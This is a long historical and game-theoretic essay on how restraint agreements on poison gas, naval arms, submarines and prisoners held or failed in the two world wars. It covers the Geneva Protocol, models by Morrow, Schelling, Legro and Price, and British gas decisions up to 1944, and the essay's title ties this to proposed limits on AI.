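# How mutual restraint agreements fared in major wars, from poison gas to naval arms limits, and what this suggests for limits on AI

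## The agreements and what it means for one to hold in war

States that might one day fight each other have often made restraint agreements in peacetime, limiting a weapon or practice through a treaty, a protocol or an exchange of public pledges. When war comes, each government has to decide whether to keep the agreement, though breaking it might win a battle and nobody can force the enemy to keep it. Between 1899 and 1936 the great powers made a series of these agreements, on poison gas, warships, submarines and prisoners of war, and the two world wars then tested most of them, with varied results. Armies used gas on an enormous scale in the First World War but left their stocks almost untouched in Europe in the Second. In the Second World War, submarines of several navies also sank merchant ships without warning, despite rules against it. These cases provide much of the historical evidence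 on whether proposed limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would survive a conflict.

### The gas declaration of 1899 and its failure in 1915

The peace conference at The Hague in 1899 adopted declarations against several new weapons, including bullets that flatten inside the body and explosives dropped from balloons (Ford, 2021, *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*). The very short declaration on gas was a promise not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The promise applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, and it lapsed once a state outside the declaration joined the fighting.

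Germany, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Japan all ratified the declaration, and so became bound by it, in 1900. Britain joined in 1907, according to the register of parties in the Dutch government's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The United States never joined, but it stayed out of the war until April 1917, so the declaration still bound all the main belligerents when large-scale gas warfare began in 1915.

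The slide into gas warfare began with irritants. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's history of chemical warfare, SIPRI (1971), describes French soldiers using tear-gas cartridges and grenades soon after the war began. In October 1914 the Germans fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at Neuve-Chapelle, but the French apparently noticed nothing unusual. In January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, where the cold kept the chemical from vaporising. By then the western front had settled into trench warfare, Germany had nearly exhausted its pre-war stock of explosives, and the naval blockade had cut off the Chilean nitrates it needed to make more. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it to the enemy.

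On 22 April 1915, German troops released poison gas near Ypres in Belgium. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* puts the release at 168 tons from 5,000 cylinders and the resulting gap in the Allied line at more than four miles. The Germans could not exploit the gap because their high command had treated the attack as a trial of an experimental weapon and refused the local commanders extra reserves.

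According to Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, Germany's legal defence was that gas from a cylinder is not a projectile. That may satisfy the wording of the 1899 declaration, but a separate Hague rule forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" however an army delivered them. The legal historian Miloš Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, gives more weight to an older German doctrine that military necessity overrides international law in an emergency. He also notes that German scholars of international law said little about the attack.

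The Allies decided in early May to answer with gas, and the British did so at Loos in September. Mattox quotes a British corps commander, Sir Charles Ferguson, who called gas "a cowardly form of warfare" but argued that the army must copy it if that was the way to win. This retaliation in kind, answering a restricted weapon with the same weapon, turned one side's breach into general practice within months. The belligerents used about 3,600 tons of chemical agents in battle in 1915, 15,000 in 1916, 35,000 in 1917 and 59,000 in 1918. Mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in July 1917, burned the skin, so a gas mask alone did not protect against it. By July 1918 gas shells made up half of a typical German divisional ammunition dump.

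Gas caused roughly 1.3 million casualties, at least 91,000 of them fatal, and more than half of the dead were Russian. SIPRI took these totals from the American officer Augustin Prentiss, and they are rough for every country except Britain and the United States. Whether gas affected the outcome is less clear. Two British official historians concluded that it "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". SIPRI doubted that a careful historian would go so far, since some engagements, notably in the German offensive of spring 1918, would have ended differently without gas. But SIPRI agreed that gas alone won neither the war nor any battle.

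### Limits on possession, limits on use and rules on treatment

Some agreements of the next two decades limited possession, meaning how many weapons, or what kind, a state could build or keep. In the Washington naval treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted fixed ratios between their tonnages of large warships and stopped building battleships for a time. The London naval treaty of 1930 extended tonnage limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, though France and Italy stayed outside that part. At the next London conference Japan walked out and Italy refused to sign, which left Britain, the United States and France as the principal signatories of the treaty of March 1936.

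A limit on use forbids a weapon, or a way of using it, in war but leaves states free to make and store it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, on gas and bacteriological weapons, is the main example. The London treaty of 1930 also included a limit on use, in its rules on how submarines must treat merchant ships. A separate protocol of November 1936 restated those rules without an end date, and Germany accepted them that month.

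The Geneva convention of July 1929 on prisoners of war falls outside both groups because it concerns people, not weapons. It required captors to treat prisoners humanely and give them rations equal to those of their own troops at base. It also forbade reprisals against prisoners, so one side's cruelty gave the other no legal excuse to retaliate against them. Germany, Britain, France, Italy and the United States had all ratified it by 1939. Japan had signed but not ratified it, and the Soviet Union had done neither.

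| Agreement | Rule | Position of the great powers in 1939 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | No projectiles whose sole object is to spread gas | All parties except the United States | Limit on use |
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Tonnage ratios for large warships | No longer in force | Limit on possession |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No use of gas or bacteriological weapons | All parties except the United States and Japan | Limit on use |
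| Prisoner-of-war convention, 1929 | Humane treatment, no reprisals | All parties except Japan and the Soviet Union | Rule on treatment |
| London naval treaty, 1930 | Tonnage limits on smaller warships; submarine rules | Tonnage limits expired; submarine rules still in force | Limit on possession and limit on use |
| London naval treaty, March 1936 | Limits on the size and guns of warships | Britain, France and the United States | Limit on possession |
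| London submarine protocol, November 1936 | Submarine rules of 1930, without an end date | All parties | Limit on use |

How an agreement comes under strain depends on what it limits. A limit on possession comes under strain before the war, while rivals watch each other's shipyards, and governments generally drop it once fighting starts. A limit on use is easy to keep until war begins, but may then be a serious military handicap. A rule on treatment covers people already in enemy hands. A government that mistreats its prisoners risks retaliation against its own captured soldiers, provided the enemy holds enough of them.

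### Why the Geneva Protocol banned only first use

The Protocol grew out of a failed proposal to ban exports of poison gas, which the United States made in May 1925 at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. In committee, states without a chemical industry objected that an export ban would leave them defenceless against states that had one (Zanders, 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Delegates also had no good way to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. They concluded that a ban on trade made no sense without a ban on use, and they took the text for one from a treaty on submarines and gas that the five naval powers had signed at Washington in 1922. That treaty had never come into force because France disliked its submarine clauses and refused to ratify it. Poland added bacteriological warfare to the new text, and delegates signed it on 17 June 1925.

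Making and storing gas remained legal under the Protocol. The great powers had settled that point earlier, when a subcommittee at Washington reported that nobody could supervise research into new gases and that several known gases had large peacetime uses. The Protocol also has no inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, classes it as "a rule of warfare, rather than an arms control agreement".

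The ban on use did not cover every war either. The parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves", which Zanders reads as making the Protocol a contract. On his reading, a state that uses gas releases its enemy from the promise, and the Protocol does not protect peoples or states outside it, such as a colony, an insurgent movement or a country that has not ratified. Many governments spelled this out in reservations, formal conditions that a state attaches when it joins. The list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1925) shows that France, Britain and the Soviet Union all reserved the right to ignore the ban against non-parties and against any enemy who broke it, or whose allies did. Germany and Italy ratified without reservations, but on the contract reading they too could retaliate.

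This left a promise not to be the first side in a war to use gas, which is why NTI calls the Protocol a no-first-use agreement. Governments therefore kept preparing for gas warfare. In 1938 the Soviet defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, reaffirmed the Protocol and added that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas against an enemy who used it first.

Such an arrangement depends on knowing who broke the rule, but the Protocol set up no way to verify compliance. Accidents, unauthorised acts and false reports could set off retaliation by mistake. During the Spanish Civil War, newspapers carried many accounts of gas shipments and gas attacks, but SIPRI found only one with "any ring of truth", a tear-gas shelling in August 1936.

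France ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1926, Italy and the Soviet Union in 1928, Germany in 1929 and Britain in 1930. The United States and Japan were the only great powers that had not ratified it before the Second World War, according to FAS. The United States did so in 1975 and Japan in 1970, according to the Dutch government register. The Protocol therefore did not apply between those two countries after Pearl Harbor, and the US Army's 1940 field manual noted that no treaty barred the United States from using gas. Nor did the Protocol govern Japan's conduct in China, although China had joined in 1929. The older Hague treaties were the ones that might have restrained Japan there.

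### When an agreement holds, and why

An agreement held if the conduct it limited stayed rare while the parties could have engaged in it and had a reason to. "Rare" allows for a few accidents and local breaches. The other two conditions are needed because a country that has no gas shells, or would gain nothing from firing them, is not keeping a promise when it doesn't fire them.

The 1899 declaration plainly failed this test, and so did the Geneva Protocol in Ethiopia. Italy had ratified the Protocol without reservation, and Ethiopia joined in the autumn of 1935, just as Italy invaded. By December Italian aircraft were dropping tear gas and then mustard gas, which they later sprayed from onboard tanks over troops, roads and the town of Korem. Soviet writers later attributed 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties to chemical weapons. Italy first denied the reports, then argued at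 the League of Nations that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for other illegal acts, and accused the Ethiopians of torturing prisoners. SIPRI judges that gas probably shortened the war but did not decide it.

An agreement can also hold without having caused anything. Several other things might keep a weapon out of a war:

- fear of retaliation in kind, on the battlefield or against cities;
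- low military value, meaning that commanders expect the weapon to help less than the alternatives;
- unreadiness, a shortage of shells, masks, transport or trained troops;
- taboo, a shared sense that using the weapon is wrong in itself, whatever its costs and benefits;
- law, the wish to keep a promise or to avoid the penalties of breaking one.

How much each factor mattered is disputed, even for gas. Prentiss's figures imply about 11 casualties per ton of gas in the First World War and 5 per ton of high explosive, which suggests gas was not useless, though Prentiss served in the US Chemical Warfare Service and had a professional interest in the answer. But gas depends on the wind, masks reduce its effect, and it is awkward to handle. Mattox thinks that since 1918 the great powers may have found chemical weapons more trouble than they are worth, and doubts that moral scruples were the main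 reason they were rarely used.

SIPRI reached a similar verdict on the Second World War. It found that lack of military interest, fear of retaliation and lack of material made the legal constraints on starting gas warfare "virtually irrelevant" as a direct influence. But it also thought the law had helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, and so had contributed to the unreadiness and reluctance that restrained its use during the war. If that is right, the causes cannot be weighed separately, because the law helped to produce the others. The claim is hard to check, and SIPRI admitted that little could usefully be said about the strength of the legal constraint.

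The absence of a weapon does not settle the matter, because nearly all of these explanations predict it. In terms of probability, the odds between two explanations after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how likely each explanation made that observation:

odds after = odds before × P(no gas, given fear) ÷ P(no gas, given law)

Suppose fear of retaliation alone would have kept gas out of a war nine times in ten, and law alone would have done so just as often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a war without gas does not change the odds between the two explanations. Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other can change them, such as a record of what officials said when they decided not to use gas.

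One British decision early in the First World War shows the difference such a record makes. Chemists at Imperial College, London, offered the army an irritant, ethyl iodoacetate, for clearing dug-outs. The British rejected it for fear that using it might lead the Germans to do the same. They did not consider the substance poisonous enough to break the Hague rules, though from the outside the decision looks like respect for those rules.

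Italy used poison gas against Ethiopia even though both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, and the law alone was not enough to stop Italy. The comparison is imperfect, because Ethiopian soldiers also had nothing to protect their skin from mustard gas. Italy therefore had more to gain from using it, as well as less to fear, than it would have had against a European army.

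## What theory says about restraint between enemies

Ethiopia had no way to punish Italy for using gas. When both sides in a war can hurt each other, the threat of retaliation can partly enforce restraint in place of a court. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, gives a simple account of when that threat is enough.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two countries at war decide each month, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep a ban on poison gas or break it. Each scores 3 if both keep the ban and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the violator scores 5 and the victim 0. These scores are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real war, but they capture a common situation in which each side would most like to be the only one using gas, but would rather neither side used it than both.

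If the war lasted a single month, each country would do better by breaking the ban whatever the enemy did. It would score 5 instead of 3 if the enemy kept the ban, and 1 instead of 0 if the enemy broke it. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both would break the ban and score 1, although both could have scored 3 by keeping it.

Repetition changes the result. Let p be the chance that the war goes on for another month, which game theorists call "the shadow of the future". Suppose each country keeps the ban until the enemy breaks it and then uses gas for the rest of the war. A country that keeps the ban can expect a total of

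3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − p)

A country that breaks it scores 5 in the first month and 1 in every month after that:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p ÷ (1 − p)

Keeping the ban is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, which simplifies to

p ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

Restraint can last if there is at least an even chance of another month. If that chance is 0.9, keeping the ban is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. If it is 0.4, keeping the ban is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7.

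The chance of another month needed to sustain restraint depends on the scores. If a surprise gas attack promised a breakthrough worth 9, the chance would have to be at least 0.75. If retaliation meant gas on cities, so that mutual gas warfare scored −5, a chance of 0.2 would be enough. If gas were so awkward to use that its military value was low, and even unanswered use scored only 2, commanders would leave it alone without any agreement.

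The calculation no longer favors restraint when the victim cannot retaliate, as Ethiopia could not in 1935. The violator then gains 5 every month, for a total of 5 ÷ (1 − p), which is larger than the 3 ÷ (1 − p) from restraint however likely the war is to continue. Only some other penalty, such as sanctions or an ally's intervention, could make restraint the better choice.

Restraint also weakens as a war nears its end, because p, the chance of another round, falls. If both sides knew which month would be the last, they would break the ban in that month, since no retaliation could follow. Then neither would have a reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that real people do not behave like this. In long games of known length, they play much as they do when the length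 is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. Governments seldom know which month a war will end, though they may see that the end is close. The simple game also leaves out what happens after the war, such as trials of the losing side's leaders.

Permanent retaliation is only one possible rule. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated dilemma against one another. The winner, "tit for tat", cooperated in the first round and then copied whatever its opponent had done in the previous round. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. But these victories depended on which programs it faced, and tit for tat has not been proved the best rule in general. The folk theorem shows that almost any level of cooperation, including none, can sustain itself in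 a game that may go on for long enough. Repeated play therefore makes it possible for enemies to keep an agreement but does not guarantee that they will.

### False alarms and the price of forgiveness

So far each side has known exactly what the other did. In a real war, accidents, unauthorised attacks and false reports can mislead them. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that one side wrongly concludes that the enemy has used gas. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. If both sides had promised instant and permanent retaliation, the ban would probably collapse even though neither wanted to break it.

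Tit for tat is less drastic but does not solve the problem. One side retaliates for an attack that never happened, the enemy answers the next month, and the two keep taking turns attacking. Each scores 5 one month and 0 the next, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 they had before.

A more patient rule would be to retaliate only after reports of gas in two consecutive months. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two in a row during the 60 months is only about 2%. But an enemy who worked out the rule could use gas every other month without punishment. That enemy would average 4 a month, more than it would get from honest restraint, and the victim would average 1.5.

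Forgiveness is harder to exploit when it is unpredictable. A single violation gains the violator 2 points in the month it happens. If the victim retaliates once, and the violator accepts this and returns to restraint, the violator loses 3 points the next month. In a war that is likely to continue, a side that retaliates at random two times out of three imposes an average loss of 2, which cancels the gain. If it forgave more than one violation in three, violations would become profitable. If both sides forgave one in three, a false alarm would set off two real violations on average before the exchange died out.

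A side can also miss a real violation, as the French apparently did at Neuve-Chapelle in 1914. An attack the enemy doesn't notice brings no retaliation, so poor information weakens deterrence as well as causing false alarms.

### Morrow: treaties as shared expectations

If many patterns of restraint can sustain themselves, the two sides need to know which one they are in. The political scientist James Morrow bases his theory of the laws of war on this point in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a seminar series at New York University. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Morrow stresses that each side must also expect the other to play its part. He calls that expectation a common conjecture, and in his view a treaty records it, including which acts are forbidden and what will follow if someone commits them.

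Ratification is then a public signal that a state intends to comply. Some states that don't intend to comply also don't ratify, because a state that plans to break the rules may not want its own soldiers to expect restraint. Morrow sees Japan's failure to ratify the 1929 prisoner-of-war convention as an early sign of how it would treat prisoners. The signal is far from perfect, though, since Italy had ratified the ban on gas warfare before it used gas in Ethiopia.

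Morrow's chapter in *Modeling Minutia* (2009) treats wartime restraint as three connected games, one between soldiers on the battlefield, one between an army and its own men, and one between the two governments. In the battlefield game, soldiers from opposite sides meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to keep the rules or break them. Both score 0 if both comply and −1 if both break the rules. If only one breaks them, he gains a benefit, called the temptation, minus his personal distaste for doing it, which ranges from 0 to 1 across the army. His victim loses an amount called the vulnerability.

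Suppose the temptation is 0.1 and the vulnerability −1.1. This might describe soldiers deciding whether to accept a surrender that could be a trick. Morrow's formulas then allow three outcomes, and each would sustain itself:

- about 11% of soldiers break the rules;
- about 89% do;
- all of them do.

The soldiers and the scores are the same each time, and only the soldiers' expectations about the enemy differ. That is why Morrow thinks prewar treaties and training can matter. But if the vulnerability were −1.5, the only remaining outcome would be that everyone breaks the rules, and no treaty could help.

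An army that wants its soldiers to follow the rules has to spend resources on monitoring them, and it loses the soldiers it punishes. In the model, it enforces the rules fully when detecting violations takes few resources, and otherwise not at all.

The game between governments treats a war as a series of battles, each of which moves one side a step closer to total victory. Breaking the rules raises the chance of winning the current battle but also has a cost. Leaving retaliation aside, a government orders violations when

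value of winning this battle instead of losing it > cost of violating ÷ gain in the chance of winning

Suppose using gas would raise a country's chance of winning a battle by 10 percentage points but bring losses equal to 2% of what the war is worth. The right-hand side is then 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or 0.2. One battle is unlikely to change a country's prospects by a fifth of everything at stake early in a long war, but it may when victory is one battle away.

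Morrow argues that a government that gains from breaking the rules at the outset should do so on the first day. If both sides comply at first, he concludes, the side closer to winning is more likely to break the rules first, partly because a beaten enemy cannot retaliate. But he also describes Iraq turning to gas against Iran to make up for a weakening position on the battlefield, which points the other way. One reason, suggested by the repeated game, may be that leaders who expect defeat to destroy them care as little about later retaliation as leaders who expect to win soon.

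Morrow argues that a treaty backed by retaliation helps only when each side would gain from its own violations but lose more from the enemy's. If neither side would gain, they need no treaty, and if only one would, the treaty will probably fail. He also expects more trouble with rules that thousands of individual soldiers can break, such as those on taking prisoners, than with rules on weapons that senior commanders control. He later tested these ideas on twentieth-century wars.

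### Schelling: clear lines

The economist Thomas Schelling studied which limits enemies could settle on when they could not negotiate. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes informal experiments in which people had to coordinate without talking. In one, players acted as opposing commanders who each wanted as much land as possible but also wanted to avoid a clash. Each drew a boundary on a map, and the two sides clashed unless their boundaries matched. Fourteen players on each side drew theirs along the river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. The map also had roads, but none stood out as the river did.

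Schelling applied the idea to gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the passages. "Some gas", he wrote, "raises complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances". The two sides might have limited gas to soldiers, to defending armies, to shells, or to attacks that followed a warning. Some of these rules might have made better sense than a total ban, but with a total ban neither side had to guess which rule the other had in mind.

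He therefore thought that the Geneva Protocol did not by itself explain why armies did not use gas in the Second World War, but that it offered a rule both sides could keep if they chose. Even the United States, which was not a party, could adopt it as the only rule available.

A total ban is also easier to observe, which reduces the noise problem. Any gas attack breaks a rule of "no gas", but under a rule of "no gas against civilians" the victim has to judge what the attacker was aiming at. Germany's argument in 1915 that cylinders were not projectiles shows the weakness of a partial rule. However, once one side crosses a clear line, there may be no obvious place to stop.

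### The security dilemma

Two governments may both want to observe a limit and still break it out of fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the standard account of this problem, which he called the security dilemma. In this dilemma, measures one state takes to defend itself make others less secure. The danger is greatest when defensive preparations look like offensive ones and when striking first brings a large advantage. A government may then attack because it thinks the enemy is about to, although neither had planned to.

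Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, illustrates inadvertent escalation with the killings at Wounded Knee in 1890. US soldiers were searching a Sioux village, and people on both sides were armed and frightened. One rifle went off by accident, and general shooting followed.

The Geneva Protocol limited only the use of weapons, so it left this danger in place. Shells that one army stored as a deterrent could look to its enemy like preparation for an attack. If the security dilemma is the main cause of escalation, limits should fail first on weapons that depend on surprise or that a side could lose if it waited to use them.

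### Price: the chemical taboo

All of these accounts assume that governments feared gas in particular. In their 1996 essay *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than firebombing or submarine attacks on civilian shipping. They answer that decades of treaties and public argument had set gas apart as something civilised states did not use. Without that stigma, they think, gas might well have become a standard weapon.

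Much of the stigma against poison gas arose by accident. The delegates of 1899 accepted a ban largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, lobbyists for the chemical industry and the gas-warfare services in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which helped the campaign against it. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, pushed through a total ban on first use instead.

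Price and Tannenwald's main evidence against a pure deterrence explanation is that armies refrained from using gas in several wars where the enemy could not retaliate with it, including the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the American war in Vietnam. They add the United States' decision not to use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands. However, American forces used a great deal of tear gas in Vietnam, so that case supports the argument only for lethal gas, and the Pacific case fits less well because Japan did have chemical weapons. Legro notes that the Allies accepted flamethrowers as a way to kill Japanese soldiers in caves, even though some of them considered gas illegitimate.

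Governments have also changed how they talk about gas. In 1915 Germany openly argued that gas was no crueller than artillery, but Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s did not defend it as humane. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, although governments that denied using gas may simply have feared the consequences of admitting it.

They also argue that the taboo was weaker outside the group of states that regarded one another as civilised. Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not belong in that group. This fits the history but makes the theory harder to test, because the countries that Europeans called uncivilised were often the ones that could not retaliate. The taboo and the fear of retaliation therefore both predict gas in Ethiopia and restraint in Europe.

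In a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Price defended the taboo on gas without claiming that dying from gas is worse than dying from other weapons. He argued that people can think all weapons are awful and still want to keep an existing prohibition. He also conceded that the taboo has helped make conventional weapons seem normal.

### Legro: military culture

In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, Legro (1996) looks for the causes of restraint inside the armed forces. He argues that each service has an organisational culture, a set of beliefs about the right way to fight, which influences what the state wants. A service gives money and attention to the methods it favours, which makes them look more practical than the ones it neglects. Legro says most theories of cooperation skip this step because they assume that governments already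 know what they want.

In the repeated game, military culture would change the scores, so two countries in the same war can face quite different choices. Officers who have built their navy around submarines may score unrestricted attacks at 5. Officers who think gas would only slow their own advance may score it at 2, and they will hold back whatever the enemy threatens.

Legro's most distinctive prediction is that a military service's response to accidents depends on whether it favours the weapon involved. A service that favours the weapon will treat an ambiguous incident as proof that the enemy has broken the rules and press for a response. A service that dislikes it will play the incident down, accept that it was a mistake and try to reassure the enemy. Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, put accidents down largely to chance. Traditional organisation theory predicts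 that all militaries will press to escalate, because they all favour offensives and freedom of action. Legro tested these ideas on British and German conduct in the Second World War.

Legro's theory could become circular if historians inferred a service's culture from its wartime actions and then used that culture to explain the same actions. To avoid this, he looks for evidence of culture in planning documents, exercises, internal correspondence and memoirs. Even then, a service's beliefs may just reflect its country's position. Britain depended on merchant shipping, for example, so it had good reason to dislike submarine attacks on it. Legro denies that culture can be reduced to such circumstances, and the comparison of different services and countries must support that claim.

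### Where the predictions differ

| Account | Restraint should last when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game | Both sides can retaliate and expect the war to continue | Lasting restraint towards an enemy who could not retaliate in any way |
| Morrow | Both sides have ratified, violations are easy to detect and neither is close to victory | Ratification makes no difference, or losing sides usually break the rules first |
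| Schelling | The rule is all-or-nothing and easy to observe | Partial limits outlast total bans |
| Security dilemma | Striking first brings little advantage | Restraint lasts although surprise would have paid well |
| Price | Leaders regard the weapon as illegitimate | Leaders' private records weigh only costs and benefits |
| Legro | The armed services think the weapon a poor way to fight | Services with opposite doctrines behave alike |

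Several of these causes can work together. A taboo may make gas politically harder to use, and a military culture hostile to gas may lower the expected gain, so that a weaker threat of retaliation is enough to deter its use. The accounts differ most clearly on how a state responds to a report that the enemy has used gas. Under a strict rule of retaliation, it responds in kind at once. If Legro is right, an army that dislikes gas looks for a reason to call the report a mistake. If Price is right, leaders may hesitate even after confirming the report, and in private give the weapon itself as their reason.

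## Wartime decision records: why gas was not used in Europe

The best evidence for choosing between these accounts is what ministers and officers wrote when they considered using gas or heard that the enemy had used it. Many of the British papers survive. For Germany, historians have army files and the postwar statements of two important witnesses. General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, wrote a history for the US Army in 1948–49. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, testified about gas at his Nuremberg trial. SIPRI, writing in 1971, had no information on whether Soviet commanders ever considered using gas.

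### The pledges of 1939 and the invasion threat of 1940

On 1 September 1939 Hitler told the Reichstag that "whoever fights with poison gas will be fought with poison gas". Two days later Britain and France jointly declared that they would keep to the Geneva Protocol, and Germany made a similar pledge that month. SIPRI concluded that none of the major powers was ready to start a gas war at that point, although each suspected its enemies of planning one. Germany had the largest stock, but its army lacked the protective equipment to risk using gas in Poland or France.

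British officials soon had doubts about their own pledge. In October 1939 the War Cabinet stepped up production of phosgene and mustard gas, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*. In April 1940, army and air force staff officers questioned whether a policy of using gas only in retaliation would last "when the gloves are really off". Sir John Dill, who became head of the army that May, argued in a memo that a country fighting for its existence should use "whatever means appear to offer the best chance of success" (quoted in von Hippel 2022).

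Britain's obvious use for gas was against German troops on the landing beaches. It had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas, which aircraft could have sprayed from tanks. SIPRI thought this was enough to hit the first wave of an invasion, and found some evidence that the government would have allowed it. It judged that the risk of retaliation was lower than it later became, because most British civilians had gas masks and gassing cities would have done Germany serious political damage. Hitler never launched the invasion, so no one had to decide whether to order a gas attack.

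Winston Churchill, the prime minister, set his own rule on 28 September 1940: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." This seems to rule out using gas first on the beaches, but he wrote it in an instruction about retaliating against German civilians and may not have had an invasion in mind. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940), which followed on 8 October, covered the case in which Germany gassed British civilians as part of an invasion. Even then, the planners wanted to target first the troops coming ashore and the ports and airfields supporting them.

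British officials also feared that talking about gas might bring on a gas war. In late 1940 the commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and suggested threatening retaliation. Legro found that the War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and thought an empty threat would show Germany that Britain was afraid of gas. In January 1941 Churchill told the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services, to keep British gas precautions out of the newspapers and off the BBC. He expected Germany to use any publicity as an excuse to attack first.

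### Churchill's promise to Stalin, 1942

In early 1942 Stalin feared that Germany was about to use gas on the eastern front and asked Churchill for help. Churchill offered to retaliate on the Soviet Union's behalf. This alarmed the Chiefs of Staff, because the promise might pull Britain into a gas war and they could not verify Soviet reports of gas attacks.

In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, Churchill promised that Britain would not use "this odious weapon" first. He also said Britain would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself and would respond by gassing military targets across Germany. He left himself a way out, since Britain would act only "if we are satisfied that this new outrage has been committed by Hitler".

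On 7 May the Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Germans were firing chemical mortar bombs in the Crimea. A Soviet account quoted by SIPRI says German troops also forced poison gas into quarry tunnels near Kerch, where soldiers and civilians were sheltering, and that more than 3,000 bodies were found there. German military authorities reportedly admitted that month that their forces had used gas in the Crimea by mistake, but Ochsner wrote that orders specifically prohibited using gas to clear the caves at Kerch. If the Soviet account is right, Germany committed a large breach of the Protocol and Britain did not respond with gas.

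The German government replied to the broadcast by accusing Churchill of planning to use gas first and inventing a German threat as cover. This may have been only propaganda, but the security dilemma predicts this kind of suspicion.

Britain repeated its warning in April 1943. In June President Roosevelt, who had already threatened Japan over its use of gas in China, extended the American threat to all the Axis powers. He promised "the fullest possible retaliation" for gas attacks on any Allied country and said that the United States would never use gas first. That pledge was the clearest public American commitment to the Protocol's rule.

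### Churchill's request of July 1944

In the spring of 1944 Churchill considered cutting the number of people who made gas weapons. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised him to wait until after the Normandy landings, and he agreed. About a week after the landings, Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at Britain, which soon killed some 2,700 people. Some British officials proposed gassing the launching sites, but General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, firmly opposed this.

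In a minute of 6 July, Churchill asked the Chiefs of Staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He wanted to be able to "drench the cities of the Ruhr", but only if Britain's survival depended on it or it would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection as "simply a question of fashion changing", like the length of women's skirts. *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) quotes his argument from the same minute that Germany had held back only because it feared retaliation, so what was bad for Germany must be good for Britain.

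Churchill raised the idea again on 18 July, at the committee responsible for defence against German flying bombs and rockets. He suggested deterring the coming V-2 rockets by threatening to answer them with gas. R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's head of scientific intelligence, attended. *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* (Jones and Lewis, 1987) reports that some of those present spoke firmly against the idea and nobody spoke for it. It adds that British intelligence then put the V-2 warhead at three to seven tons, when it was really one, and feared up to 4,000 civilian casualties from each rocket. Churchill therefore greatly overestimated the threat he wanted to deter. The paper also corrects a claim that he had wanted to use anthrax. He had asked only about gas, and the Chiefs of Staff added a short passage on biological weapons.

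The military planners delivered their answer in late July. American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) summarises their reasons:

- gas attacks would take aircraft away from the bombing of German industry and cities, which the planners thought more effective;
- gas would probably not be decisive;
- Germany would probably retaliate against England with devastating effect, and might also use gas elsewhere in Europe or on Allied prisoners of war.

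Churchill replied on 29 July that he was "not at all convinced by this negative report". He gave way, but complained that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

The planners made no moral arguments, but this is weak evidence of what they believed. Churchill had asked for a study by "sensible people" and not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so an officer who thought gas was wicked had good reason to write about aircraft instead. Churchill's remark about parsons suggests that he suspected this, or had heard the moral case from someone else. The report is good evidence that the military objections were enough to stop him, but not that his advisers had no others.

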